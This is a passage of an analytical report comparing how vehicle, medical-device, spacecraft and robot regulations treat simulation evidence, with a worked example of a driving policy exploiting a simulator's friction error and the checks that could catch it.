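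The regulation leaves the comparison with reality fairly loose. It accepts tests of parts as well as of the integrated simulator, so a manufacturer may validate the tires, sensors and road model separately. The authority must assess the documents but need not run its own physical tests of the simulator. The regulation also sets no required level of accuracy, and JRC argues that simulators vary too much for common thresholds to be meaningful. JRC considers validation alone insufficient because real-world data are hard to obtain and cover only a limited range. For that reason, the regulation also covers management, staff and code.

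The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' trade group, called the simulation rules in the draft global regulation "extremely prescriptive" because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the rules set no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. The second complaint applies equally to Part 4. A manufacturer can't know in advance how much evidence is enough, and two authorities could reach different decisions on the same file.

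According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new UN rules also rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale. A June 2026 proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The UN is discussing general rules for simulated tests of vehicles and parts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists safety margins and credibility levels among the points that participants in a May workshop still had to settle.

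Simulation is only one part of the evidence for an approval. The EU regulation also prescribes tests of the vehicle itself, using dummy cars, motorcycles and pedestrians. In one test, a vehicle ahead brakes to a stop at 6 meters per second squared or more. In another, a vehicle cuts into the lane at various distances and speeds, including some at which no car could avoid a collision.

### Medical devices and spacecraft

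The FDA's guidance begins with the decision a model will inform. For instance, a manufacturer might use a model to calculate the stresses in a range of stents and choose which size to test in the laboratory. The evidence for the model should be stronger when the model has more influence on the decision and when a wrong decision could do more harm. Part 4 weighs similar factors in its second step.

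The FDA guidance also recommends assessing how relevant the validation tests are to the model's intended use. This would matter if an engineer had used the model to optimize a stent's shape, because tests on older shapes might not cover the stresses in the new one. However, the guidance is not binding. It covers models built on physics or other known mechanisms, not standalone machine-learning models, so a world model would fall outside it.

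NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grades evidence on scales from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4, which JRC offers to carmakers as templates. For input data, level 3 requires a link to a "sufficient referent" and level 4 requires a link to the real system. JRC's definition of a referent includes more detailed simulations, so a model can get a good grade even if no one has compared it with reality.

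Another of these scales grades how much a simulator and its use have changed since the previous release, from 4 for nearly identical use to 1 for a major difference. An assessor could apply this scale to learned policies. If a retrained policy makes the simulated car move in ways that earlier policies never did, the simulator's use has changed even though its code has not, and the earlier validation should count for less.

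### Robots in factories and homes

Safety rules for industrial robots mostly don't depend on whether a policy is good. ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots and the cells they work in, relies on protections that work whatever the robot's program commands, including fences, emergency stops, monitored speeds and limits on the force of contact with a person. Engineers check these protections through inspections, measurements, practical tests and design reviews. If a learned policy swings an arm toward a worker, a separate safety system has to stop it. The standard has no equivalent of Part 4 for deciding when simulated tests of a learned policy count as evidence.

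This approach protects people from a bad policy without relying on its simulated score. It does not show that the policy can do its job, so the manufacturer or buyer has to find that out another way. The approach is also harder to apply to a humanoid. A fixed arm usually becomes safe when it stops, but a walking robot that loses power falls over, so its balance controller affects people's safety.

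Household robots are outside the scope of ISO 10218, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers machines in factories and homes. It is due to replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, and it requires manufacturers to consider the risks of "self-evolving behaviour". If a safety function depends on machine learning with such behaviour, an outside body must assess the machine. It is less clear whether the term covers a policy that trains in a simulator and does not change once on the robot.

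For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer must describe in the technical file, where appropriate, the system's limits and how it was developed, tested and validated. The file could include simulated tests, but the regulation does not specify what would make them credible. A manufacturer could therefore report a policy's success rate in the simulator it was trained in without breaking any rule specific to simulation. Any outside body involved would have to ask for better evidence on its own initiative.

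### A driving policy trained in the simulator under assessment

A tire has a limited amount of grip, which braking and steering have to share. If a_x is the car's braking deceleration, a_y its sideways acceleration, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}\;\le\;\mu g.$$

Suppose a simulator wrongly applies the friction limit to braking and steering separately. With μ = 0.8, the simulated car can brake at 7.8 meters per second squared and swerve at 7.8 at the same time. The combined acceleration is 11.1, or 41 percent more than a real tire can provide.

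The manufacturer calibrates the simulator on straight-line braking and validates it on curves at constant speed. The two data sets are separate, and the simulator matches both perfectly. But a policy trained there to avoid collisions will learn to brake and swerve at full force at the same time. At 20 meters per second, the simulated car can then move 2 meters sideways within 12.3 meters of road. A real car would need at least 14.0 meters, even if it could turn instantly. The simulated car can therefore avoid an obstacle that appears 13 meters ahead, but a real car cannot. If the reward also favors speed, the policy may learn to pass parked cars faster than is safe, because in the simulator it can always swerve in time.

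This error could easily go undetected under Part 4. Manufacturers validate a simulator in scenarios described by features such as speeds, distances and road conditions. A scenario in which the car meets an obstacle on a dry road at 20 meters per second may lie well within the validated envelope. But the validation data don't include the car's response, which the policy chooses.

The same gap appears in JRC's guide, under which the test environment is assessed "regardless of any specific ADS [automated driving system] implementation/performance". This is practical because one validated simulator can serve many versions of the driving software. It works less well when training has steered the policy toward the simulator's errors, because the simulator's average accuracy can then differ greatly from its accuracy in the situations the policy reaches. JRC also explains that the record-keeping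 rules do not cover simulator versions used only in development. An authority could therefore receive a complete file on the test simulator without learning that the policy was trained in an almost identical one.

None of these texts clearly requires a manufacturer to validate the simulator on the behavior the policy has learned. The closest is UN Regulation No. 171, as published on EUR-Lex. Its performance measures compare the driving system's own results in virtual and real tests, whereas Part 4 compares the simulation model with the real world. If the virtual and real results differ too much, the assessor may ask for new tests, and the manufacturer must explain the difference. But the annex mostly uses "should" instead of "shall", and it does not single out the maneuvers in which the policy departs furthest from the validation data. The regulation also applies only to cars with a responsible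 human driver.

Published descriptions of the new UN rules do not mention such a requirement either. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, emphasizes that simulators must be credible and their limitations understood. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the driving-simulator vendor rFpro, says manufacturers must also explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. This helps only if a real-world test has revealed the discrepancy.

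The authority's own tests may not be an independent check. The draft UN Regulation includes confirmatory tests, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's safety claims. According to a European Commission proposal summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may run these tests virtually, within the scope of the simulator used. If they use the manufacturer's training simulator, the car will again brake and swerve with grip that no real tire has. The EU's physical cut-in tests could expose this error because they include cases close to the limit of what a car can avoid.

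An authority could also ask for a more targeted check. The manufacturer would record the combinations of braking and sideways acceleration in the policy's simulated rollouts, find those furthest outside the validation data, and stage them on a test track. Mouret and colleagues similarly chose the gait most unlike the others for each hardware trial of their four-legged robot. Part 4 gives an authority some grounds for this request, because it defines validation in terms of the simulator's intended uses. The manufacturer would need to repeat the check after each retraining, since a new policy may exploit a different simulator error. However, Part 4 allows manufacturers to carry over validation results from earlier assessments.

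The EU regulation requires one comparison between the policy's predicted and actual performance, but only after the vehicle is on the road. Each year, the manufacturer has to show that its vehicles' safety record is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. It must also report without delay every crash that causes an injury needing medical attention. Suppose the assessment predicted one such injury per 10 million kilometers, but the true rate is one per 2 million. A fleet of 1,500 cars that each drive 50,000 kilometers a year would cover about 15 million kilometers in ten weeks. The authority could then expect seven or eight injury reports, rather than the one or two implied by the assessment.
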